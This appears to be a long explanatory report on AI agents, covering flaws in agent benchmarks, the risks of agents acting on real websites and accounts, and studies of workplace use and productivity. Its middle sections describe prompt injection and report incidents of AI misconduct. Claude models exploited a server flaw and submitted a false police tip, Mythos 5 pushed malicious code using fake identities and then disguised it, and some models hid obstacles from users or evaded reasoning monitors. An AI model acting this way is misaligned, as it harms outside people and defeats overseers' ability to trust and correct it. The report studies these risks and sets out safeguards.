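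A tight limit like this can only lower scores, but it probably wasn't the main reason agents failed in 2025. The evaluators had extended the time limit considerably and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, and the model still completed only 3.75% of the projects.

Software can hold agents back in less obvious ways. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops in these tests, so agents have to use free alternatives. An early command-line harness for the Remote Labor Index steered models towards the video generator Veo 3, whose mistakes in written text counted against the models. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also understates ability. It gives models 79 tools, many of which repackage Python libraries that the models could probably use better directly.

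In 21 of 36 comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the highest setting to show a model's best performance. They may have to try several settings and pay full price for each.

That price is a serious obstacle. The Center's limit is $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, so one pass through the 240 projects could cost up to $12,000 for most models and $36,000 for Claude Fable 5. The Princeton team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of its Online Mind2Web tests because it expected them to cost about $20,000.

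### Grading by model and by program

The Center adjusted one threshold in its automated judge for the Remote Labor Index until the judge accepted about 3% of the work from four earlier models, about the same share as people had accepted. When the Center then used the judge on two newer models, it accepted far more of their work than people did.

| Model | Accepted by people (%) | Accepted by the automated judge (%) |
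|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 18.8 |

Across all the models, the judge's ranking was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. But the judge overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3, and was about right for the earlier models. Its scores are therefore useful for tracking which models are ahead, but not for estimating how much work they can do. Dividing the scores by a fixed number wouldn't correct them, because the size of the error differs between models.

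The Center's explanation is that judging this work is itself a job for an agent. To assess the bathroom design with the faked picture, a judge has to choose the right program, open the 3D file, rotate it, compare it with the picture and decide whether a client would pay for the design. Agents are weakest at these computer skills, so an AI judge tends to have the same limitations as the agent it is judging. The newer models' work probably also looked better at a glance, which would help it pass with a judge that couldn't inspect it properly.

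A simpler kind of judge uses only the material it is given and opens no files itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, writes this judge's verdict as *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the work and *C* is the material the evaluator supplies. If *C* contains the bathroom picture but not the 3D model, the judge cannot discover the fake. An agent acting as the judge can collect more evidence, but how well it does so is limited by how well it can use the software.

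Model judges do much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, reports that people who regraded 450 answers without seeing the model judge's scores agreed with the judge on 419. The judge accepted 22 answers that people rejected, and rejected 9 that people accepted. These disagreements would raise the score on this sample from 47% to 50%.

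Grading programs can miss serious errors. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested automatically written graders for 38 office tasks at Scale AI. All of them gave the reference answers full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in each document, an error that would make it useless in practice. None of the graders failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks.

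Grading programs can also reject good work. After Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench, the researchers checked its failures by hand and found eight tasks where its answers deserved credit. Some graders had penalised tiny rounding differences, and some tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. After the researchers corrected the grading and removed one impossible task, the score rose to 95%. Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored around 20%, because a grading error causes a failure only when the agent has got nearly everything right.

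When evaluators can't rely on automatic graders, they use human judges. On the Remote Labor Index, three judges spending 11 minutes on each of 240 projects need about 132 hours for every model tested. A quicker precaution is to damage a good answer on purpose, as Shi and colleagues did, and check that its score drops. Validating the new CORE-Bench results took the team three days. Correcting a grader also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless the old work is regraded.

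### When 92% means two finished tasks out of ten

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks, and a rubric gives one point for each of ten requirements.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with all ten requirements met | 2 | 6 |
| Other tasks | 8, each missing one requirement | 4, each with nothing usable |
| Average score | 92% | 60% |
| Tasks completed | 20% | 60% |

Agent A has a higher average score than Agent B but finishes a third as many tasks. It could still be more useful if a person can find and fix the missing requirement in a few minutes. If finding it means checking the whole document, Agent B may save more time, especially since its failures are easy to see.

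The gap is just as wide for some current models. Snorkel AI has a programming benchmark with 196 checkpoints that also measures how code quality declines as a project grows. In one run, GPT-6 Astra solved 136 checkpoints (69.39%) by the most lenient measure, called core solve, and 32 (16.33%) by the strictest. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than that run on the lenient measure (73.98%) and lower on the strict one (14.29%).

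An average can also hide a fatal error. In the experiment with altered numbers, 13 of the 38 graders detected the mistake, but they averaged it with so many correct items that the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

Shi and colleagues recommend combining partial credit with strict checks on essential facts. If item *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and score *s*ᵢ, the total would be

score = *G* × Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

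where the weights add up to 1, and *G* is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise. A financial memo with a wrong headline figure worth 5% of the marks would score 95% without *G* and zero with it. Someone who knows the work has to decide which facts are essential, and this adds to the cost of every task. A badly written check is also more damaging here, because it can turn good work into a zero. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent that schedules a meeting correctly but with a small difference in formatting or timing can get the same zero as an agent that did nothing.

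Partial credit therefore tends to inflate scores, while strict checks can deflate them.

### Answers on the open web

An agent with a search engine can sometimes find a benchmark's answers online. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the Princeton team found eight cases in which agents had located the official answers, either in a research paper or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

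*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often search agents find a benchmark's answers online while taking the test. The researchers gave three of Perplexity's search agents the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy on Hugging Face that included the answers. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which would change the overall score by half a point at most. That could reorder two closely matched models but would not make a weak one look strong. Blocking Hugging Face also does not block copies of the answers on other sites.

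Agents find leaked answers much more often when the questions come from older exams. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. For 60 of them, the agent visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could not have added much to its score.

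Leaked answers matter more when the model doesn't already know the material. Wang and colleagues tracked the provisional answers of another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent had a correct provisional answer at 19% of the 769 steps where a leaked answer appeared, and at 79% one step later. Part of that rise is artificial, because steps with no provisional answer counted as wrong.

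Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate may be too high, because their detector found openly leaked answers for only three of those questions, which together are worth about two percentage points.

Models may also have learned the answers in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools, where a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct. On such questions, an agent can guess the answer and use the web only to confirm it. The researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of these correctly without searching.

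With search, every model scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, which put it behind DeepSeek v3.2, a model it had beaten easily on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem harder in themselves, because people solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. Scores on old questions therefore overstate how well agents find things they don't already know.

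Tasks can also become impossible or too easy as time passes. Brand and Burnham found two GDPval tasks that relied on pages no longer online, and the impossible CORE-Bench task needed a dataset from a dead link. Missing sources like these lower scores. But about 5% of GDPval tasks are set at a time that has now passed, which can make them too easy. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent working today can look up what happened, while the professional who wrote the original had to forecast it.

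The simplest defence against leaked answers is a list of blocked sites, which the Remote Labor Index uses because some of the freelancers' work is online, but copies turn up on other sites. Wang and colleagues prefer a closed collection of documents that every agent searches, but an agent then doesn't have to cope with the real web, and the collection still has to exclude the answers. Valyu, a research agent that seems to rely on selected sources, found no leaked MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test written from articles in PubMed, the medical research database. New questions avoid most of these problems, but they take a lot of work. For LiveBrowseComp, three people tried to solve each question, and the researchers rejected it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. The questions will also need replacing once newer models have learned the answers.

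### Clear instructions and no colleagues

In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, an agent gets one written request, works alone and hands in its files. Brand and Burnham point out that human workers often go back and forth with a client to agree on the goal and get feedback, and that employees also have to follow company policies and keep track of other projects. The evaluators also removed confidential information from the task files, which may make them simpler than real ones.

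Leaving all this out mostly makes agents look more useful than they would be in a job. It could occasionally make them look less useful, since an agent that misunderstands the request can't ask a question or correct its work after feedback.

APEX-Agents is more realistic in one respect, because its simulated workplaces contain duplicate files and half-finished work from unrelated projects. However, its developers used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. If real tasks are easier, the scores understate how well agents would do on them.

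METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that automatic tests overestimated what an agent could do in programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of a set of software issues. METR then checked whether the project could accept the code as it was, looking for errors in core functionality, missing tests, missing documentation, formatting problems and code that would be hard to maintain. The model is now old, but software tests still don't check the quality of documentation.

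Reviewing work this thoroughly takes experts' time, so realistic tests tend to be small. METR's 38% has a margin of error of 19 points. Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work has only 11 tasks, so each task changes the completion rate by nine percentage points.

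## What goes wrong when agents act on real websites and accounts?

Testers reset a benchmark's software after every attempt, so a failure there only lowers the agent's score, but nobody can reset a real website or account. A user can throw away a bad summary that an agent writes, but if the agent emails 200 customers a summary containing last year's prices, some of them may place orders before the user notices.

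Some of these mistakes are easy to repair, but others are permanent. A user can restore a deleted calendar entry in seconds, and may be able to recover a mistaken refund by writing to the customer. Deleting a published password doesn't make it secret again, because someone may already have copied it.

The agent also acts with the user's authority. A bank that receives a payment request from a logged-in account may be unable to tell whether the customer or their agent filled it in. That authority makes the agent useful, but it also gives other people a reason to try to steer it.

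### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page includes a sentence telling AI assistants to rank that hotel first. If the agent obeys, the user gets a bad recommendation. If the agent can also read the user's email and send messages, a stranger's text could lead it to disclose private information.

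The weakness arises because the user's request, the harness's instructions and the hotel's page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The harness labels each part, and training teaches the model to follow the user and treat web pages as information. But the model learns this behavior from examples, and no software enforces it. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers solved by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models have no such internal boundary and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

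An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A user may ask it to work through a to-do list in a shared file, which means following instructions someone else wrote. The agent has to judge which ones the user would want it to follow.

Companies have reduced the success rate of these attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 23.6% of test cases without special protections and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a different browser test, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Both results are at least a year old, and neither covers models now on sale.

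An attacker can keep trying, so an error rate of 1%, which would be excellent for most office work, can still let an attack through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can also put the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

Developers therefore also limit what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI's dots, for example, need the user's approval for purchases. A firm can give an agent read-only access to most files, or its own email account with only the relevant messages in it, so that a successful attack does less damage. Willison, the programmer who tested Anthropic's first computer-use model, argues that agents are dangerous when they combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. Removing any one makes it much harder for an attacker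 to steal data, but it also makes the agent less useful, since a personal assistant that handles email needs all three.

Asking the user to confirm an action works as a safeguard only if the request shows what the agent will do and the user reads it. Someone who approves "buy headphones, £60" may not notice that the delivery address is wrong.

### Unintended actions in Anthropic's tests

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on their own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

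In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not the submission of forms in general. A list of forbidden actions blocks only the ones its writer thought of. Limiting the agent to reading pages would have prevented the tip, but also ruled out many of the tasks the test was meant to cover.

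The police found the submission marked as spam and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the event, and they called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic classifies most cases in the report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip seems different because the model met no obstacle and treated a real form as part of an exercise.

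Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal, and less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Outsiders can't check how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic was still searching a much larger set of transcripts when it published the report.

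Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says the new tools blocked every case in the report, and it is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. It had already introduced a classifier to detect when models try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, this classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

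### A real software project in a cybersecurity test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access so agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

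Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

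The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from the behaviour, but warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. But in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly, so these conditions don't explain every case.

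The agent may also have thought the people were part of the simulation. AISI's researchers tested this by replaying the scenario. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate (AISI, 2026). The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

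Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. Anthropic argued, when writing about its own earlier cybersecurity incidents, that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable about attacks, and we can't tell from AISI's runs how often an office assistant would misbehave. But both organisations describe agents that keep trying to get past obstacles when they should stop, and agents can also meet obstacles when making a booking or filling in a tax form.

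AISI has since tightened its network controls and improved its monitoring. It now requires a specific reason for internet access, and it checks that the intended route to a solution works. It also worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted.

Training may help too. OpenAI built a test from an earlier incident involving Hugging Face to see whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

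### Reports that leave out the obstacles

Users often see only an agent's final message. Suppose a manager asks for the year's travel spending, and the March file is missing. An agent that adds up the other eleven months and mentions the gap has done useful work. But if the agent presents that sum as the annual total, the manager may set next year's budget too low.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception".

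OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. The instructions are part of the harness, so developers using the same models in other software would probably need to write similar ones.

The model's written reasoning is a second source of information and might mention the missing file even if the final message does not, but this check may be getting weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, highlights OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores on alignment tests therefore mean developers are losing ground.

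The harness's record is harder to dispute because it still contains the error for the missing file, whatever the model writes afterwards. A firm can have a program compare the final message with this record and flag any failed call that the message doesn't mention. This check won't catch an agent that never looked for the March file.

### Websites that turn agents away

Websites may block or forbid even careful agents. Many sites use puzzles and traffic filters to stop automated visitors, because bots can overload a server, copy a site's contents or buy up scarce tickets. Others forbid automated access in their terms of service. Shops also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since an agent that goes straight to one product doesn't look at advertisements or suggested purchases.

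When a user gives an agent a password, the agent logs in to an account that the user has a right to open, but the user may have agreed to terms that forbid automated use. The website's operator can usually close the account if it notices. Whether it can also sue the agent's developer depends partly on laws against unauthorised access to computers, which legislators wrote with human intruders in mind.

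The leading dispute in the United States is over shopping. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, accusing it of sending the agent in its Comet browser into customers' Amazon accounts without identifying it as an agent. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has that customer's permission. In March 2026, a federal judge in California sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling, reasoning that the agent also needed Amazon's permission. An appeals court put the ruling on hold later that month. Neither decision was a final ruling on whose permission an agent needs.

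If Amazon's view prevails, browser agents will still be able to operate almost any website, but their developers will need each site's permission. That would weaken the case for computer use as a universal interface, and large shops could reserve their pages for their own agents or for partners. If Perplexity's view prevails, sites may put more effort into technical barriers, which would also inconvenience human customers.

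### Which permissions will firms grant?

A firm can decide separately for each kind of action whether someone should check it. That decision depends mainly on how much a mistake could cost, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it would affect people outside the firm. At an error rate of 1%, a £20 refund carries an expected loss of 20 pence, probably less than the cost of a check. A £5,000 payment carries an expected loss of £50, so a check is probably worthwhile.

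| Action | Likely result of a mistake | A cautious permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading project files | A wrong answer that staff can correct | Read-only access to that project |
| Drafting a customer email | Wasted time | No approval needed until someone sends it |
| Refunding up to £50 | A small loss | Automatic, up to a daily limit |
| Paying a new supplier | A large loss that may be hard to recover | Approval by a named employee |
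| Filing a form with a public authority | A false statement in the firm's name | An employee reviews and submits it |

The software around the model has to enforce these limits. A daily limit written into the agent's instructions is only text in the context window, and the model could ignore it after reading a planted instruction or while pushing to finish the task. A payment system that rejects refunds over the limit will stop the agent whatever the model decides.

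Firms that follow this reasoning will probably give agents wide access to read and draft well before they let them send messages, make payments or publish. They may loosen the rules for one action at a time, starting with those for which employees have approved hundreds of requests and found almost nothing to correct. That record is weaker evidence of how an agent will handle attacks, because hundreds of ordinary requests may not include a hostile one.

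## What has happened where people and firms use agents?

Researchers need evidence beyond benchmarks to learn how often people give work to agents, whether that work gets done faster, and whether anyone loses a job as a result. Companies that run agents can count what users ask for, but their logs don't show whether the results were useful. To measure a gain in output, researchers have to compare work done with the agent to similar work done without it, preferably choosing at random which tasks get the agent. Effects on employment appear in payroll and contract records, where AI is only one influence among many.

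### Who uses agents, and for what?

Perplexity, the AI search company that Amazon sued, launched a browser called Comet in July 2025. Its built-in agent can click, type, shop and send email. Yang, Yonack and colleagues studied hundreds of millions of requests from millions of users in the browser's first three and a half months (*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, 2025). All but one of the researchers work at Perplexity. They counted a request as agentic only if the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, so a web search alone didn't count. An automated classifier sorted every agentic request from 100,000 randomly chosen users of the agent.

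| Topic | Share of agentic requests (%) | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36 | Editing documents, managing accounts, email |
| Learning and research | 21 | Coursework, summarising research |
| Media | 16 | Social media, videos |
| Shopping | 10 | Finding and filtering products |
| Everything else | 17 | Travel, job applications |

Help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9% of requests, and ten of the 90 tasks made up 55% of requests. About 55% of requests were for personal purposes, 30% for work and 16% for education. The researchers left out company accounts, so these figures probably understate how much people use agents at work.

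People in digital technology were the largest group, at 28% of the users of Comet's agent. Relative to their share of users, people in marketing and sales used it most. They made 1.46 times as many agentic requests as that share would predict, while people in public service and safety made about half as many as theirs would. Early enthusiasts also had a large effect on the results, because an average user from the first group to get Comet made nine times as many agentic requests as one who joined when it opened to everybody.

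Most of what researchers know about how agents are used comes from American platforms. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, notes that there is little evidence on how people use agents on Chinese services.

The Anthropic Economic Index is Anthropic's regular report on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, such as how much autonomy the user had given it and whether it had succeeded. In the chat application, users worked back and forth with Claude in about 52% of conversations and handed over the whole task in 45%. These figures include ordinary chatbot questions, so they don't measure the use of agents alone. Claude's judgments of its own success also have the weaknesses of any model judge. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) adds monthly data from Cowork, an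 agent for office work, and a survey of users on how AI is changing their jobs.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex, to compare three groups of users: individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limit. The paper treats the staff as a preview of what other workplaces may do once agents are easy to adopt. That is plausible for software companies, but few workplaces have colleagues who build the agent and can explain how to use it.

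### How closely do people supervise agents?

In 2025, most agents inside companies worked in short stretches. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Their main results come from 86 systems that organisations were already using or piloting. Of these, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, compared with the hundreds that agents can take on long benchmark tasks. Some 74% relied mainly on people to judge whether the agent's work was good enough.

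The jobs were often routine paperwork or support. One team's agent prepared requests for insurers to approve treatment, so that clinicians didn't have to. Another helped software engineers sort incoming faults by urgency. Quick responses were often unnecessary, since 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. The teams said that even these slow agents were ten times as fast as people.

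Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Several teams chose to start with employees because a mistake inside the firm does less damage and a colleague is more likely to notice it. Reliability remained the developers' biggest problem, and firms also limited agents' freedom to improve it. Switching to a newer model didn't always help, because it could break a workflow built around the old one.

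The researchers found participants through professional networks and events for agent developers, and focused on systems that had reached users. The survey therefore indicates how working systems operated in 2025, but not how many projects firms abandoned.

People give coding agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every action in advance to watching for signs of trouble. This works for code, because a programmer can restore an earlier version, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

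Personal agents have reached many people quickly, but there is little public data on how people use them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That figure doesn't show how many of them still give Muse work. OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December, too recently for anyone to have studied how subscribers use them.

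### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. Each programmer listed real tasks from a project they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

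The effect is the change in average time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer with AI, so a task that took two hours without it took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had forecast 38%.

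The programmers chose their tasks before the coin toss, so splitting one task into three or producing extra code couldn't improve the result for AI. But the conditions were difficult for AI. The projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on these projects for about five years. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say their results don't imply that AI is useless in other settings. The models in the trial are also now very old.

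METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18 | −38 to +9 |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4 | −15 to +9 |

Both groups in the second trial were faster with AI, but the interval for each group's speedup includes zero. METR also considers the results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

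This could hide a large gain. In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, and the other four take five hours each by hand but one hour each with AI. Using AI for all ten cuts the total from 32 hours to 16. If the programmer keeps the four long tasks out of the trial because a coin toss might require doing them by hand, the researchers see only the other six and find no effect.

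METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to accept tedious work. Some had trouble recording their time because they did other things while an agent worked. One programmer finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, roughly adjusts for the missing tasks and programmers. It estimates a 20% speed-up under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The true figure could still be higher, because nobody recorded how long the missing tasks took. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

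### What workers believe they gain

METR has looked for cheaper ways to measure the gain, starting with a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed (METR, 2026). Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

METR expected this difference because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might get an agent to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand. But if the project didn't need the chart, this speedup adds almost nothing to the value of the research.

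Even the lower figures may be too high. The first trial found a 40-point gap between the gains programmers believed they had made and the measured result. METR's employees, who know about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

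METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff to estimate how much time the agent saved them. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated time without AI ranged from about 1.5 times the time spent for one employee to 13 times for another.

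These estimates can include work that people would not have done without AI, as with the unnecessary chart. Epoch AI, which used a similar method on the public record of changes to Codex, warns that some of the code would have been too much work to write by hand. Without AI, the programmers would have left it out or found a simpler solution, so the time needed to reproduce it exactly overstates what they gained.

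### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

These figures don't measure productivity. An agent may use 200 lines where a person would have written 100, or write programs that nobody needed much, and writing useful code is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic model to estimate how much difference this makes. Kwa is a researcher at METR, and not all of Kwa's colleagues there agree with the analysis.

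The model treats research output *Y* as a combination of code, *C*, and everything else, *E*, such as planning experiments and interpreting the results:

*Y* = *C*^β × *E*^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor *M* and nothing else changes, output rises by *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8, or about 2.8. An eightfold increase in code would mean a little under three times as much research per person.

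This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's first trial, tasks done with AI produced between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines as tasks done without it. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, a figure near the middle of that range, its real output has grown to about 4.4 times what it was. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI helps less with the most important code, then gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times.

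The company's overall progress would rise by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that progress grows with labour to the power 0.55. A gain of 2.8 times per researcher would then speed up research by about 1.8 times, if computing power stayed the same.

Putting the newer figure of 45 into Kwa's simple formula would give a gain of 6.7 times, but that estimate is much less reliable. The two figures have different baselines, and as the volume of code grows, it is less likely that every line is as valuable as one an engineer wrote by hand in 2024.

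Anthropic's rate of progress is better evidence of how much AI helps its research than its code is. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic removed much of the strongest evidence from the published assessment, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

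Suproteem Sarkar, an economist, found in 2025 that companies merged about 39% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) after Cursor made its agent the default. Merged pull requests are a more meaningful measure than lines of code because somebody at the company had to accept the changes. But as Becker and colleagues point out, programmers who use AI may divide the same work into smaller requests.

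### Customer service, office tasks and freelance jobs

The best-known workplace study outside programming followed 5,172 customer support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that the workers resolved 15% more problems an hour with it, and that the least experienced gained the most. The final version of the study was published in 2025, but the assistant was an earlier kind of system that only suggested replies. The workers decided what to send, so the result doesn't show what happens when an agent deals with customers alone.

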